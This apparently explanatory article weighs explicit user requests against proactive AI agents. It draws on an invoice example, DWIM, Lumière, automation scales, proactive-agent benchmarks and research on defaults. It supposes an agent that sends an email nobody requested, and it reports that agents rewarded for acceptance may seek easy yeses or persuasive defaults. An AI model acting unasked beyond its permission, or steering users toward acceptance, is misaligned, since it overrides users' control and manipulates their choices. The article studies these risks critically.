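# Requiring Users to State Requests Explicitly as an Oversight Safeguard

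## What is an explicit request, and what can an agent do without one?

An explicit request is an instruction that a user puts into words, or gives by another deliberate act such as pressing a button, before a computer system starts a task. Most familiar software works this way, and AI agents (programs built on language models that can act, for instance by sending email or buying things) can too. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), published when OpenAI released such an agent in July 2025, includes the sample request "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". The agent would do the shopping, but only after a user typed in the request.

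An agent that waits to be asked lets the user decide what should happen before anything does. Proactive agents instead start work or propose actions based on inferred goals, which are things the agent concludes from context or behaviour that the user wants, without being told. OpenAI launched one such product, dots, in September 2026. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company's promise of finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask".

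Researchers use the word "proactive" loosely. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that it covers simple reminders and recommendations as well as systems that anticipate a goal and act on it. A reminder leaves the user with much more control, because the whole decision is still theirs.

### One overdue invoice

A freelance illustrator invoiced a magazine €800 for a job, with payment due on March 1. It is now March 22 and the magazine has not paid. Her AI agent can read her accounts and send email from her address. A reminder to the magazine can come about in at least five ways.

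Suppose a user types "send the magazine a friendly reminder about the invoice", and the agent writes the email and sends it. She had the idea and specified the details she cared about, namely the client, the invoice and the tone. The agent chose the wording. She could have prevented the email by not asking for it, which is an easy veto because she doesn't have to notice anything to use it. Her request also has a scope, the set of actions that one can reasonably take it to authorise. Looking up the editor's address is within that scope. Adding a late fee, or chasing a second client while the accounts are open, would be overreach, an action outside the scope.

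Or she types "send the magazine" and the system adds "a final notice with a late fee" in grey. She presses one key to accept and another to send. The grey text is a suggestion, meaning text or an action that a system offers and the user may accept, change or ignore. Writing to the magazine was her idea, but the final notice and the fee came from the system. She accepted them, and could have typed something else instead. This is a borderline case of an explicit request, since she did act deliberately before the agent started, but anyone who later reads the log will think she wrote the whole sentence herself.

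In the third version she has typed nothing. The agent has gone through the accounts, found the late payment and drafted a reminder email. It tells her on screen that the magazine is 21 days late and asks whether to send the reminder, and she clicks "send". The agent supplied both the idea and the details, but she could have refused. Reynar quotes a nearly identical case from OpenAI's launch material, in which an early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. The question on the screen is a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or deny an action just before the agent takes it. Permission prompts also appear during requested work, so a prompt alone does not show whose idea the task was. She can easily overlook options the prompt leaves out, such as phoning the editor or waiting another week. This is an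 example of automation bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to follow an automated system's output, or miss what it omits, even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

She might instead have decided in January, by telling the agent to remind any client who is two weeks late. That is a standing rule, a decision made in advance to allow a whole class of actions, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. Reminding late payers was her idea, but nobody thought specifically of reminding this magazine in March; that followed from the rule. She left the agent to settle any details she didn't write into the rule. She could have stopped the email by adding an exception, but only if she had thought of the magazine beforehand.

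Finally, the agent can find the late payment, write the reminder and send it without a request, a prompt or a rule. The agent supplied both the idea and the details, and nobody else had a chance to stop it. The user may hear about it afterwards. How much that helps depends on whether the action is reversible, meaning that someone can easily undo its effects. She can delete a draft, but she can't undo the effects of an email the editor has already read.

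### Inference for a request and inference instead of one

An agent has to guess in all five versions, including the first. "Send a friendly reminder" leaves open which address to use, whether to attach the invoice again, how to mention the amount and when to send. The request for a Japanese breakfast leaves even more open, since the user has named only a cuisine and a number of people, and the agent must choose the dishes, the shop, the budget and the delivery time. In both cases the agent is inferring how to carry out a request, and a system that refused to infer any of these details would be useless.

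An agent can also use inference in place of a request, working out what should be done from the fact that a payment is late and that people usually want to be paid. The evidence may be just as good as when it interprets a request, but mistakes have different results. Misinterpreting a request gives the illustrator a clumsy version of something she wanted, while acting on a wrong inference without a request gives her something she did not want. She may, for example, have already agreed with the editor that April would be fine. The dispute is about inference in place of a request, since every assistant needs to interpret the requests it receives.

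When a request is vague, it is less clear what the user has explicitly asked for. A user who says "sort out my late payments" has made a request, but the agent must still decide whether that means reminders, fees, a payment plan or a lawyer. The broader the request, the more the agent chooses the goal as well as the method.

### From DWIM to the Office Assistant

Both kinds of inference are much older than language models. Teitelman (1972), in *Automated programmering*, described an assistant for programmers using the language Lisp, with a facility called DWIM, for "do what I mean". If a programmer typed DEFIN, DWIM matched it to the similar command DEFINE, printed the correction and ran the command. If the mistake was inside a program the user had written, DWIM first showed the proposed change and waited for a yes or a no. If the user didn't answer within a set time, DWIM made the correction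 anyway, a default Teitelman intended for people who start a computation and leave the room.

Users could later choose how often to be asked. The *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual describes a TRUSTING mode, which makes most corrections and reports them, and a CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, which asks first. In the manual's example of CAUTIOUS mode, DWIM asks five questions. The user answers three, and DWIM fills in "yes" for the other two after a pause. The manual justifies this by arguing that a wrong correction does no harm, because an error had already halted the program, so the user would have had to step in anyway and can undo the change. It allows one exception, a correction that sets off something destructive before the user can interrupt, and adds that no such incident had yet occurred. An agent that sends email and spends money would face this risk routinely.

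DWIM made inferences only to carry out a request, since the programmer had always typed or run something. It also shows that requiring a request doesn't protect users from asking for the wrong thing. Teitelman imagines a user who deletes a property from every item on a list called ELTS and then realises that he meant the list ELEMENTS. Both lists exist, so nothing looks like an error, and the system does exactly what he asked. The remedy was the UNDO command.

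Teitelman hoped that later assistants would "take more initiative", and two decades later a group at Microsoft Research tried this. Its Lumière project, begun in 1993, aimed to infer office software users' goals from their actions. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that watched for signs such as wandering through menus, undoing a step or pausing after a burst of activity. From these it computed the probability that the user had each of about 40 problems, and a separate probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. When the second probability passed a threshold the user had set, a small window offered advice. The user could adjust the threshold with a slider in the window, which closed with a short apology if ignored.

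Before building the prototype, the group ran a study in which human experts played the part of the software. The experts watched people's screens from another room and typed advice, which the subjects thought came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure. When they guessed wrong, the subjects tended to take the advice seriously and try the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed right and sent more of the same advice. Horvitz and colleagues call this "false confirmation". They give no counts, so it is hard to know how common the pattern was, but it is a reason not to treat a user's acceptance as proof that a guess was right.

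Microsoft shipped the Office Assistant, best known as an animated paperclip, in Office 97. Its promoters advertised that it would suggest help before the user asked (Salon, 1997). In an example from Encyc's *Office Assistant*, a user who typed an address followed by "Dear" got the message "It looks like you're writing a letter". People loathed it, and Computerwoche recalls that Microsoft switched it off by default in a later version, Office XP, and used the hatred of it in the advertising.

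The Office 97 paperclip is poor evidence that people do not want unrequested help. The shipped product ran Bayesian inference only when a user explicitly asked for assistance. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project* that the interruptions came from a fairly simple set of rules the Office team had added, which the researchers had worried would distract people. The researchers thought a system should interrupt only "with the express approval of users". Horvitz has an obvious interest in telling it this way. Still, Office 97 did not include the version with the threshold and the slider, so the paperclip's reception does not show how people would have responded to that version.

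### Shneiderman against Maes

In the same year, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the general question in public. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result immediately and can reverse it. Maes defended software agents, which she defined as personalised, proactive, long-running and adaptive. Excerpts appeared as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

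Maes argued that busy people would at some point have to delegate, because computers now gave access to a vast, constantly changing network, most users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want a mechanic to do it. Shneiderman mainly stressed responsibility. He wanted users to be able to predict what a system would do, so that they would feel in control and answer for the results, and he thought talk of intelligent agents encouraged people to blame the computer.

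Maes's mechanic analogy supports letting an agent infer how to carry out a request, but not letting it act without one. She tells the mechanic to fix the car and gives up control over how. The analogy does not cover a mechanic who collects the car from her drive because the engine sounded rough. Kasbah, a marketplace her group built, also depended on requests. A student could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD, start at $12, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months, so the student had the idea and set the limits in advance. Her film recommender Firefly comes closer to acting without a request, since it told people about films they "even forgot to ask about", but it only made suggestions.

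Shneiderman and Maes ended up closer to agreement than the title of their debate suggests. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms "below the table" as long as the visible behaviour stayed predictable. Maes agreed that users must understand their agents and never feel out of control, and said she had worked on problems where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. Neither had to deal with an agent that could write to a client.

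### Levels of automation

Meanwhile, engineers who study pilots and plant operators had been treating control as a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank had drawn up a ten-step scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from that scale to present-day AI agents. At the bottom of the scale, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, it goes ahead unless the person objects in time, which is roughly what DWIM did with its timer. Further up, the computer acts and reports afterwards, and at the top it ignores the person altogether.

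Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied levels of automation separately to four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This is an improvement because a system can be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another. The illustrator might let an agent search her accounts every night without asking but still want to press "send" herself. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a person who approves emails all day is doing a different job from one who writes them.

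Yet the ten-step scale shows only who chooses the answer and who acts on it, not who raised the question. If she approves the invoice email, it lands on the same middle step whether she asked for the draft or the agent produced it unprompted. Some newer scales do make this distinction. One of those collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has a level at which the AI plays a substantive role "but only when invoked by a human". Another, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), runs from the user as operator, who directs everything, to the user as observer, who can only watch and pull an emergency switch. At the level just below observer, the user is an approver, and the framework lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" there as an open problem.

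### When the guess is right

Suppose the agent guesses right, since a wrong guess is easy to object to. On the morning of March 22, it sends the reminder that the illustrator would have asked for that afternoon, to the same editor and in the same words, and the magazine pays. The agent has saved her a few minutes and an unpleasant chore, which Maes sees as the purpose of agents.

If an agent correctly predicts what a person would have asked for, is anything lost when nobody asks? Someone who leans towards Shneiderman could reply that the user did not send the email and may not feel answerable for it, or that nobody could have known that morning that the guess was right. A stranger possibility is that there was no settled fact about what she would have asked for until she had to put it into words, so the agent had nothing to be right about. None of these replies is obviously decisive.

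## How does an agent decide to act on a goal nobody stated?

A proactive agent has to guess what its user would have asked for and act on that guess, whether or not there is a fact about what the user would have asked for. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an example OpenAI gave when it launched dots. A dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. Once the user picks one, the dot pulls up the order and waits for approval before placing it.

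Nobody had mentioned food. The dot observed something, inferred a goal, chose how far to go, and acted. It then got an answer, which an agent can use to guess better next time. Other proactive agents follow roughly the same steps, and they can make mistakes at every one.

### What the agent sees

What an agent can infer about its user depends on what it records. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to train language models to propose tasks unasked. The researchers wrote software that logged people's typing, mouse use, clipboard and browsing, and a language model turned the logs into sentences such as "The user opens a new browser tab and navigates to the Google." Their agent read only those sentences. Agents for phones work from screenshots and taps, and some experimental agents use video from smart glasses. Dots read the apps a user has connected.

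All of these records have gaps. If the illustrator agreed to a later payment date by phone, her email and accounts still show an overdue invoice. A better model wouldn't help, because the data contains no evidence that she doesn't want a reminder sent.

Most of the time, the user also doesn't need help. Suppose an agent checks a screen once a minute for eight hours, and the user could use help at five of those 480 moments. An agent that never speaks up is right about 99% of the time. One that wrongly speaks up at 5% of the other moments interrupts the user needlessly about 24 times a day. This is why Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, want researchers to report false interventions per hour as well as accuracy.

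### Beliefs about the user and a record of permission

Tang and colleagues surveyed this research and tried to fit it into one formal scheme. They call an intervention proactive only if the agent could have stayed silent and introduced something that its instructions didn't entail, such as an occasion for helping, a moment to start or a new subgoal. By that test, the illustrator's standing rule about late payers involves no proactive decision, because her rule fixes both the trigger and the action, even though the reminder goes out without her.

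An agent cannot directly observe most of what it needs to know. In the scheme it therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over hidden states, and revises it after every observation and every response from the user. A state has five parts:

s = (x, g, n, w, e)

Here x is the state of the task and its surroundings, g is the user's goals and preferences, n is how much help the user needs and how urgently, w is how busy and interruptible the user is, and e is the long-term outcomes the user would endorse. The agent might be 95% confident that the illustrator wants to be paid this month but much less sure that she has time to look at a draft this morning.

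Tang and colleagues store permission separately, in a "permission ledger" that lists what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Any kind of evidence can change the agent's belief, but the ledger changes only when the system has verified that the user gave consent, altered its scope or withdrew it. If the illustrator has approved three reminders in a row, the agent may reasonably become surer that she likes sending them, but those approvals don't give it permission to send a fourth.

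The separation matters because of how the agent weighs its options. It adds up the expected benefits of an action and subtracts the costs of interrupting, asking questions, making mistakes and intruding on privacy. If lack of permission were one more cost on that list, a large enough benefit could outweigh it. An agent that was 99% sure the illustrator wanted the email sent would send it. Tang and colleagues instead remove unauthorised actions before any weighing takes place. An action a is admissible only if

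a is permitted by the ledger, and Pr[loss(a) > H] ≤ ε

where H is a level of loss that nobody should accept and ε is the largest tolerable probability of exceeding it. The agent that is 99% sure still can't send the email, although it can ask whether it should.

This protects the user only as far as the ledger is specific. If she once ticked a box that lets the agent "send email to clients", the agent may send the March reminder, but it may also send one to every other client. The ledger records what the agent may do, not what she has asked it to do. It also doesn't settle whether the agent should be watching, because the scheme always permits silence and a silent agent keeps observing. Tang and colleagues address this with a separate principle that sensing and memory should cover only what a declared purpose requires.

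### Silence, asking, assisting and acting

Once it has a belief and a set of admissible actions, the agent picks one of four modes. It can stay silent. It can ask a question, such as whether the illustrator has heard from the magazine. It can assist by offering something she is free to reject, such as a draft. Or it can act by using tools, committing resources or changing something outside the conversation.

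The agent compares the best admissible intervention with silence:

Δ = value of the best intervention − value of silence

The agent intervenes if it expects acting now to be more valuable than staying silent. Staying silent has value because the agent can keep watching and step in later with better evidence. An agent that only estimates the probability that the user needs help ignores what it could learn by waiting, so it will sometimes interrupt too early. It will also treat good and bad drafts alike, although the same need can justify offering a good draft but not a bad one.

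Similarly, asking a question is worthwhile only if some possible answer would change what the agent does next, apart from considerations of politeness or the relationship. If the agent would draft the reminder whatever the illustrator replied, asking would bother her needlessly.

Tang and colleagues offer all this as a language for analysis and don't assume that existing systems solve these equations. Most existing systems are much simpler. Lu and colleagues' agent has one function that takes recent events, the user's activity and the state of the computer, and returns either a proposed task or nothing. The agent has no ledger and executes a task only after the user accepts it.

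### How Lu and colleagues trained an agent to propose tasks

Training such an agent requires many examples of people who do or don't want help. Few exist, so Lu and colleagues generated most of the examples in their dataset, ProactiveBench. Starting from real logs, they had the language model GPT-4o invent jobs, simulate the computer on which someone was doing them, and play the user. An agent proposed tasks, and if the simulated user accepted one, the agent carried it out in the simulation, which produced further events. This gave 6,790 training events in coding, writing and daily life. For testing, the group kept 233 events from real computer use.

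Lu and colleagues trained a second, small model to imitate human judgments of proposed tasks. Nine language models proposed tasks for a set of events, and the researchers selected five proposals for each event. Three annotators then marked each proposal as one to accept or reject, or marked that the events implied no task at all, and the majority decided the label. The small model was trained on 1,640 of these cases and matched the annotators closely on the remaining 120. GPT-4o without this training did very badly as a substitute, approving every proposal in the cases where the annotators thought the user needed nothing.

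The imitation of the annotators then graded the proactive agents. The headline measure, F1, combines precision (here, the share of proposals that the judge accepted) with recall (the share of needs that the agent caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best agent making one proposal at a time was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-7B, a small open model, with an F1 of 66.47%. GPT-4o scored 64.60%. The fine-tuned model's score is less impressive than it looks because it combines 100% recall with 49.78% precision, which means the judge rejected about half of the proposals. An agent that never stayed silent and was right half the time would score 66.7%. The fine-tuned model's precision and accuracy are so close that it must have stayed silent on only about one event in fifty. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that most models "still frequently offer unnecessary help", even when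 told to offer only what is essential.

Offering more proposals raised the scores far more than fine-tuning did. When GPT-4o-mini could make up to three proposals at once, with one acceptance counting as success, its F1 rose from 52.15% to 78.80%. Some of that gain must come from having three chances at acceptance. Adding feedback from the imitation judge raised F1 to 79.05%, the highest in the study. When GPT-4o received feedback without the extra proposals, its recall fell from 98% to 57% because it mostly stopped making proposals.

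These models date from 2024, so we can't use their scores to predict how well GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, would do. The scoring method is less dated, and it matters more for the question of how useful a request is.

### Predicting what someone will do next on a phone

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from users' own statements of what they were doing. A phone manufacturer logged the taps, swipes and typing of 90 participants in March and April 2024. Participants filled in a short statement of intention when they switched apps. The researchers then used language models to generate many more sequences in the same form. The benchmark has 72,511 intentions and over 700,000 actions in 52 apps. A typical intention is "Order a no-ice Starbucks Latte via Meituan" (Meituan is a Chinese delivery service).

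The benchmark splits the work into understanding, prediction and execution. An agent first divides a stream of taps into stretches and describes the purpose of each. It then predicts the user's next intention from earlier ones, the time and a profile inferred from past behaviour. Finally, it carries out an intention the user has confirmed. Fine-tuning on the data raised the accuracy score by 32 points for understanding but only 10.25 for prediction. Execution, which has a separate success measure, improved by 6.9 points.

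The participants in Act2Intention described their own intentions, which makes their accounts a better source than an outsider's opinion of a log. But they described what they were about to do on their own phones. A person about to order a latte may not want an agent to order it, and may enjoy choosing. Act2Intention can show that a prediction came true without showing that the user wanted help.

A third benchmark, ProAgentBench, stays closer to explicit requests because its labels come from people actually asking for help. Tang and colleagues take a month of computer logs and treat the moments when people turned to a language model as the moments when they needed help. The benchmark therefore doesn't count needs the user never noticed. The case of OpenAI's early tester, who had forgotten to invoice a publication, would be a negative example, and an agent that spotted the missing invoice would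 lose marks for it.

Researchers have at least three proxies for whether the user wanted an action: whether someone would accept it, whether the user was about to do it, and whether the user asked for it. An agent that does well on one may not do well on the others.

### Where the guesses go wrong

The most obvious mistake is inferring the wrong goal. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a user double-clicks a code editor's icon, and GPT-4o-mini, with no other evidence of what the user wants, proposes a quick-start guide. Someone who opens a code editor is far more likely to want to write code than to learn how the program works.

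An agent can also identify the right goal but offer help at the wrong time. Lu and colleagues found that models often offered help before there was any clear sign of the user's intent, which made the proposals too abstract to use. Waiting also carries a risk. In another of their examples, a user reads the documentation for a payment service and searches for a tutorial on logins. GPT-4o stays silent, and its stated reason is that the user is "making progress methodically". The researchers count that as a missed need, and their own model offers to summarise the search results. GPT-4o's silence seems reasonable here, since many people who search for a tutorial want to read it.

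Good predictions don't guarantee good timing either. Tang and colleagues cite work on the "intervention paradox", in which a system accurately predicts which tasks are likely to fail but makes overall results worse by intervening. Intervening can rescue a failing attempt but also spoil one that would have succeeded.

The hardest mistake to detect is when the agent infers the right goal but pursues it differently than the user would have. The illustrator does want her €800, but on her own she might have mentioned the invoice at the end of a friendly note about the next commission. The agent's reminder is polite and correct, so she sends it, and a log would record a success. Act2Intention's agent addresses part of this problem by using how the user did similar things before as a guide. That should work for coffee orders, but it helps less when the user would have wanted to treat this client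 differently from the last one.

### What acceptance teaches

Lu and colleagues' stated objective is to maximise the rate at which users accept the agent's predictions. They set R to 1 if the agent proposes a task and the user accepts it, or if the agent stays silent and the user needs no help, and to 0 otherwise. This seems to reward helpfulness and restraint equally.

The researchers recorded that a user needed assistance if the annotators accepted one of the five proposals for an event. This defines need as willingness to accept something a machine has already suggested. Nobody asked what the user would have requested, so the data could not include a wish that matched none of the five proposals. The annotators were also computer science students judging logs of activity, and they would not be affected by the results.

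Users sometimes accept proposals they would not have asked for, and this can change which agent training favours. In a hypothetical example, two agents each make 100 proposals to the same user. She accepts 70 from the first agent. She would have asked for 30 of these, and accepts the other 40 because they look harmless and refusing takes thought. She accepts 50 from the second agent and would have asked for 45 of them. Training on acceptance favours the first agent, even though the second has a much better idea of what she wants.

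Some of the most useful proposals are ones the user would never have requested, because they had forgotten the task or didn't know that anything could be done. The tester who forgot the invoice could not have asked for it to be sent. In such cases, acceptance is about the best immediate evidence available, and a measure based on requests would discourage the help that makes a proactive agent worth having. But a click doesn't show whether the user was glad of the proposal or just went along with it.

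Learning during use adds another distortion, because an agent sees how users respond to its proposals but doesn't find out whether they would have welcomed help when it stayed silent. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for visible acceptance will increasingly favor moments when people say yes easily. A high acceptance rate can also come from picking easy users or from persuasive defaults. The "false confirmation" in the Lumière study was an early example of this problem.

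As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose comparing what happens when the agent intervenes with what happens when it doesn't. At real decision points, with suitable safeguards, the agent would randomly either help or hold back, and researchers would measure the outcomes that users endorse, minus the added burden, loss of privacy and risks. Researchers can partly substitute existing logs for such a trial by giving more weight to choices that the old agent made rarely and a new one would make often. But if the old agent always sent a reminder, its logs don't show what happens without one, and reweighting can't supply that information.

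Few studies of agents that act on unstated goals have measured outcomes for the people using them. Of the 13 benchmarks and studies that Tang and colleagues compare, 11 include no human outcomes. One of the other two tested smart glasses with 12 people for about an hour each. The other followed a semester of classroom use by 1,508 students but did not link sessions to individuals, so it can't show whether any given student was better off.

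### What dots do unasked

Companies have released such agents without waiting for those measurements. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that a dot, OpenAI's agent, can review connected apps and run scheduled checks when no one is talking to it. A dot can therefore start work at a set time or in response to something that appears in an app. Reynar quotes OpenAI's account of how its own staff use dots: "A bug appears in Slack, and dots immediately start investigating."

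This background research uses read-only tools, and users can set rules about what needs approval. A wrong guess at this stage results in an unwanted suggestion and some loss of privacy, but no email is sent. In Tang and colleagues' terms, a dot may observe and infer freely but needs more authority to act.

A dot starts with very little to observe. In *OpenAI's Dots*, an account of the first few days with one, Voorhees (2026) reports that it could at first use only its own virtual computer. It asked for access to other tools as Voorhees gave it tasks that needed them, and the requests felt natural. This arrangement is sensible, but because background research reads the apps a user has connected, access that the user grants for one requested task can presumably lead to unrequested proposals later.

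On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers, for whom they had been off by default at the launch nine weeks earlier. The announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives the example of a television that the user bought a few weeks ago and that is now $300 cheaper. The dot detects the price drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do that, it needs a record of the purchase, presumably from a receipt, and has to keep comparing prices after the user has stopped thinking about it. In another example, the dot detects an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal.

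Other items on the same list depend on the user having said something first. A dot that looks for apartments within "your budget and preferences" has to be told that its user is moving. One that builds a website for a side business and then "keep[s] looking for leads" is extending a job it already has. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise describes users as giving dots their goals. Much of what a dot does unasked may therefore fall between an explicit request and an inferred goal, with the user stating a broad aim once and the dot deriving tasks from it for weeks.

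Meta launched a competing agent, Muse, a few weeks before dots launched. Keverenge describes Muse as similarly intended to act across people's apps and services. Muse can also join a private network that links a user's own computers through the service Tailscale, and Voorhees would like dots to do the same. A dot can connect to only one Mac at a time, and the user has to grant permission from that Mac. Voorhees found this a nuisance when working from a coffee shop with two other machines at home, but it means a dot can't start reading a second computer until the user accesses that computer, in person or remotely, and grants permission.

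## Does having to say what they want change what people choose?

An agent's log can show either that an illustrator accepted a reminder the agent drafted, by clicking "send", or that she typed the request herself. People who prefer agents that wait to be asked tend to treat the typed request as better evidence of what she wants, because they think having to state a wish makes a person deliberate.

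That deliberation would have three steps. First, she has to notice that she wants the magazine to get a reminder. Second, she has to decide that the reminder is worth the effort of asking, which should weed out passing whims. Third, she has to settle details, such as the tone and whether to charge a late fee, and she may change her mind while doing so. These steps are hypotheses, and any of them could fail. She might never get round to asking for something she badly wants, or she might type the first sentence that comes to mind.

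Nobody seems to have run the obvious test, which is to make some users ask an AI agent for an action, offer other users the same action, and compare what they choose and whether they are glad of it later. The experiment in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) comes fairly close. People solving puzzles got help from an AI either by pressing a button or automatically after a period of inactivity. But before starting, they chose the length of that period and the number of moves, so the automatic help followed a rule they had already set, and the AI never offered help for them to accept or decline.

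### Having to ask and being asked

Montoy and colleagues tested this question in an experiment without AI. Between 2011 and 2013, they randomly assigned 4,800 emergency patients to three ways of being offered an HIV test, according to I.M. Matters' *Patients more likely to accept 'opt-out' HIV screening in ED* (2016). Staff told one group that they could let someone know if they wanted a test, asked another group, "Would you like a test today?", and told the third, "You will be tested unless you decline."

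About 38% of the patients who had to ask for an HIV test took one, compared with 51% of those who were asked if they wanted it and 66% of those who would be tested unless they declined. The 51% and 66% figures come from Be in the KNOW. The 38% is calculated by subtracting 13 percentage points from the 51%, because the researchers quoted in *US: Opt-out screening can improve acceptance of HIV testing* said that simply asking patients raised acceptance by that amount.

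The patients who had to ask had just heard that a test was available, so the 13-point difference can't be explained by their not knowing about it. They may have been embarrassed to speak up, or a direct question may have sounded more like a recommendation than the announcement did. An agent that waits for a request doesn't tell users what it could do, so they also have to think of the action themselves. The requirement therefore probably filters out more than it did for the patients.

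A Chinese fast-food restaurant provides a more extreme case. *Inviting consumers to downsize fast-food portions significantly reduces calorie consumption* (Schwartz, Riis and colleagues, 2012) reports three field experiments in which servers asked customers whether they wanted a smaller side dish, and 14–33% said yes. A 25-cent discount made no difference. Only about 1% of customers asked for less on their own, according to Dan Ariely, one of the researchers, quoted in The Dish's *Would You Like To Un-Supersize That?* (2012). Some customers may not have known they could ask, so the effort of asking may not explain the whole difference.

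The way people are asked does not always change what they do. *Invitation Choice Structure Has No Impact on Attendance* reports a trial in which staff invited 1,172 Kenyan women to a free five-day business course. Some invitations required the women to opt in and others asked them to make an explicit choice, but the wording had no effect on how many attended. Asking for a place takes little effort compared with attending for five days, so having to ask may matter most for small favours, which are a large part of what people want from an assistant.

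An AI's offer of help can also put people off. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked working adults to imagine preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had typed a request for help into ChatGPT, and others that ChatGPT had offered help unprompted. Across two experiments, with 761 and 571 participants, unrequested help threatened people's sense of competence more than requested help did, which made them less willing to accept it. In the second experiment, an offer they could refuse was not significantly less threatening than help given without asking them first.

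Harari and Amir's participants did not have to decide whether to ask for help, which weakens the apparent contrast with the HIV result. In the scenario, half of them had already asked, and people who imagine asking for help will naturally be more willing to accept it. The experiments are better evidence of how people feel about an unrequested offer than of how having to ask affects their choices.

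### A form to return or a number to call

If fewer people get something when they have to ask for it, the requirement may be filtering out people who only weakly want it, or it may be stopping people from getting what they want. Following the same people for longer can help show which is happening. Carroll, Choi and colleagues did this in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), at a large American financial company with a 401(k) plan, a retirement savings scheme to which the employer also contributes.

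Until November 1997, the company gave new employees 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the plan. About 95% returned it. The company then replaced the form with a free phone number that new employees could call whenever they wanted to enrol. Three months after starting, 69% of employees given the form had enrolled, compared with 41% of those given the phone number.

Economists call the first arrangement active choice, because people must decide instead of receiving a default. Employees who had to state a preference acted on it sooner, but they were answering a question on a form, much as a user does when a proactive agent asks whether to send a reminder. An agent that waits to be asked works like the phone number, so the result does not support requiring explicit requests.

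At this company, having to ask mostly delayed people's enrolment. The gap between the two groups shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, as more people called. Many of them had presumably wanted to enrol all along. The extra time did not lead to noticeably different decisions either. After adjusting for salary, age, sex and marital status, the savings rates people chose on the form were similar to those the phone group had reached after 30 months.

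This was not a randomised experiment, and the company changed other things at the same time. Employees with the form also believed that if they didn't join within 30 days they would have to wait until January, which could have hurried them. But if that explained the gap, the gap should have closed within a year, and it didn't. Most of the other changes made the plan more attractive, which should have led more of the phone group to join.

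Carroll and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which the effort of enrolling varies over time, so waiting for a quieter week can be sensible. But people in the model also weight everything in the future by a factor β, which is less than 1 for anyone biased towards the present. Effort next week therefore seems smaller to present-biased people than the same effort today, and they put off enrolling for longer than they themselves would think wise.

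Failing to think about enrolling seems to have been a smaller obstacle. At another company, researchers sent a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who had not enrolled. The 123 who answered must have thought about the subject, but only 3.3% of them enrolled in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. The 3.3% is only four people, but the comparison doesn't suggest that a reminder was all they needed.

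### Defaults, and what carries over to agents

The other large body of evidence compares opting in with opting out. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of data covering 73,675 people. On average, about 27 percentage points more people ended up with an option when it took effect unless they refused it than when they had to opt in. Across all the data, including amounts of money as well as yes-or-no choices, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, but it varied a great deal. Ten of the 58 results were not statistically significant, and two went the other way.

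Those figures measure the difference between an agent that waits for a request and one that acts unless stopped. They don't cover an agent that asks first, because Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with active choice. Short-run figures can also overstate the effect of a default. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run retirement saving by only 0.6% of income, partly because people change jobs and withdraw the money.

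Some of this should carry over to agents. People put off small chores whether they involve a pension or an unpaid invoice, so an agent that waits to be asked will leave undone some things its user wants. Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that defaults work better when people take them as a recommendation. An agent that has read the illustrator's accounts and drafted a message for a particular client may seem to be giving informed advice. Its proposals therefore seem likely to influence people more than a box on a standard form does, though nobody has shown this.

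But an agent's question is rarely as neutral as the company's form, because the agent usually proposes an answer. A better comparison is a postcard that Carroll and colleagues describe. It was sent to employees who had not enrolled, with a savings rate and a choice of investments already filled in, and they only had to sign and post it. Schemes of this kind raised enrolment by 10 to 25 percentage points. Reducing many possible plans to a yes or a no made the decision easier, which people who know little about investing may welcome. It also made a signature weak evidence that the person would have picked that savings rate.

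In Carroll and colleagues' model, active choice works better when people procrastinate a lot and want different things. A default works better when most people want the same thing, or when they know less than whoever sets it. But an agent can give each user a different default. If it knows a user well, its default may suit her better than any single default a company could set for its whole workforce. Otherwise, she gets a default that suits someone else, even if it includes details such as her client's name.

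### Putting a wish into words

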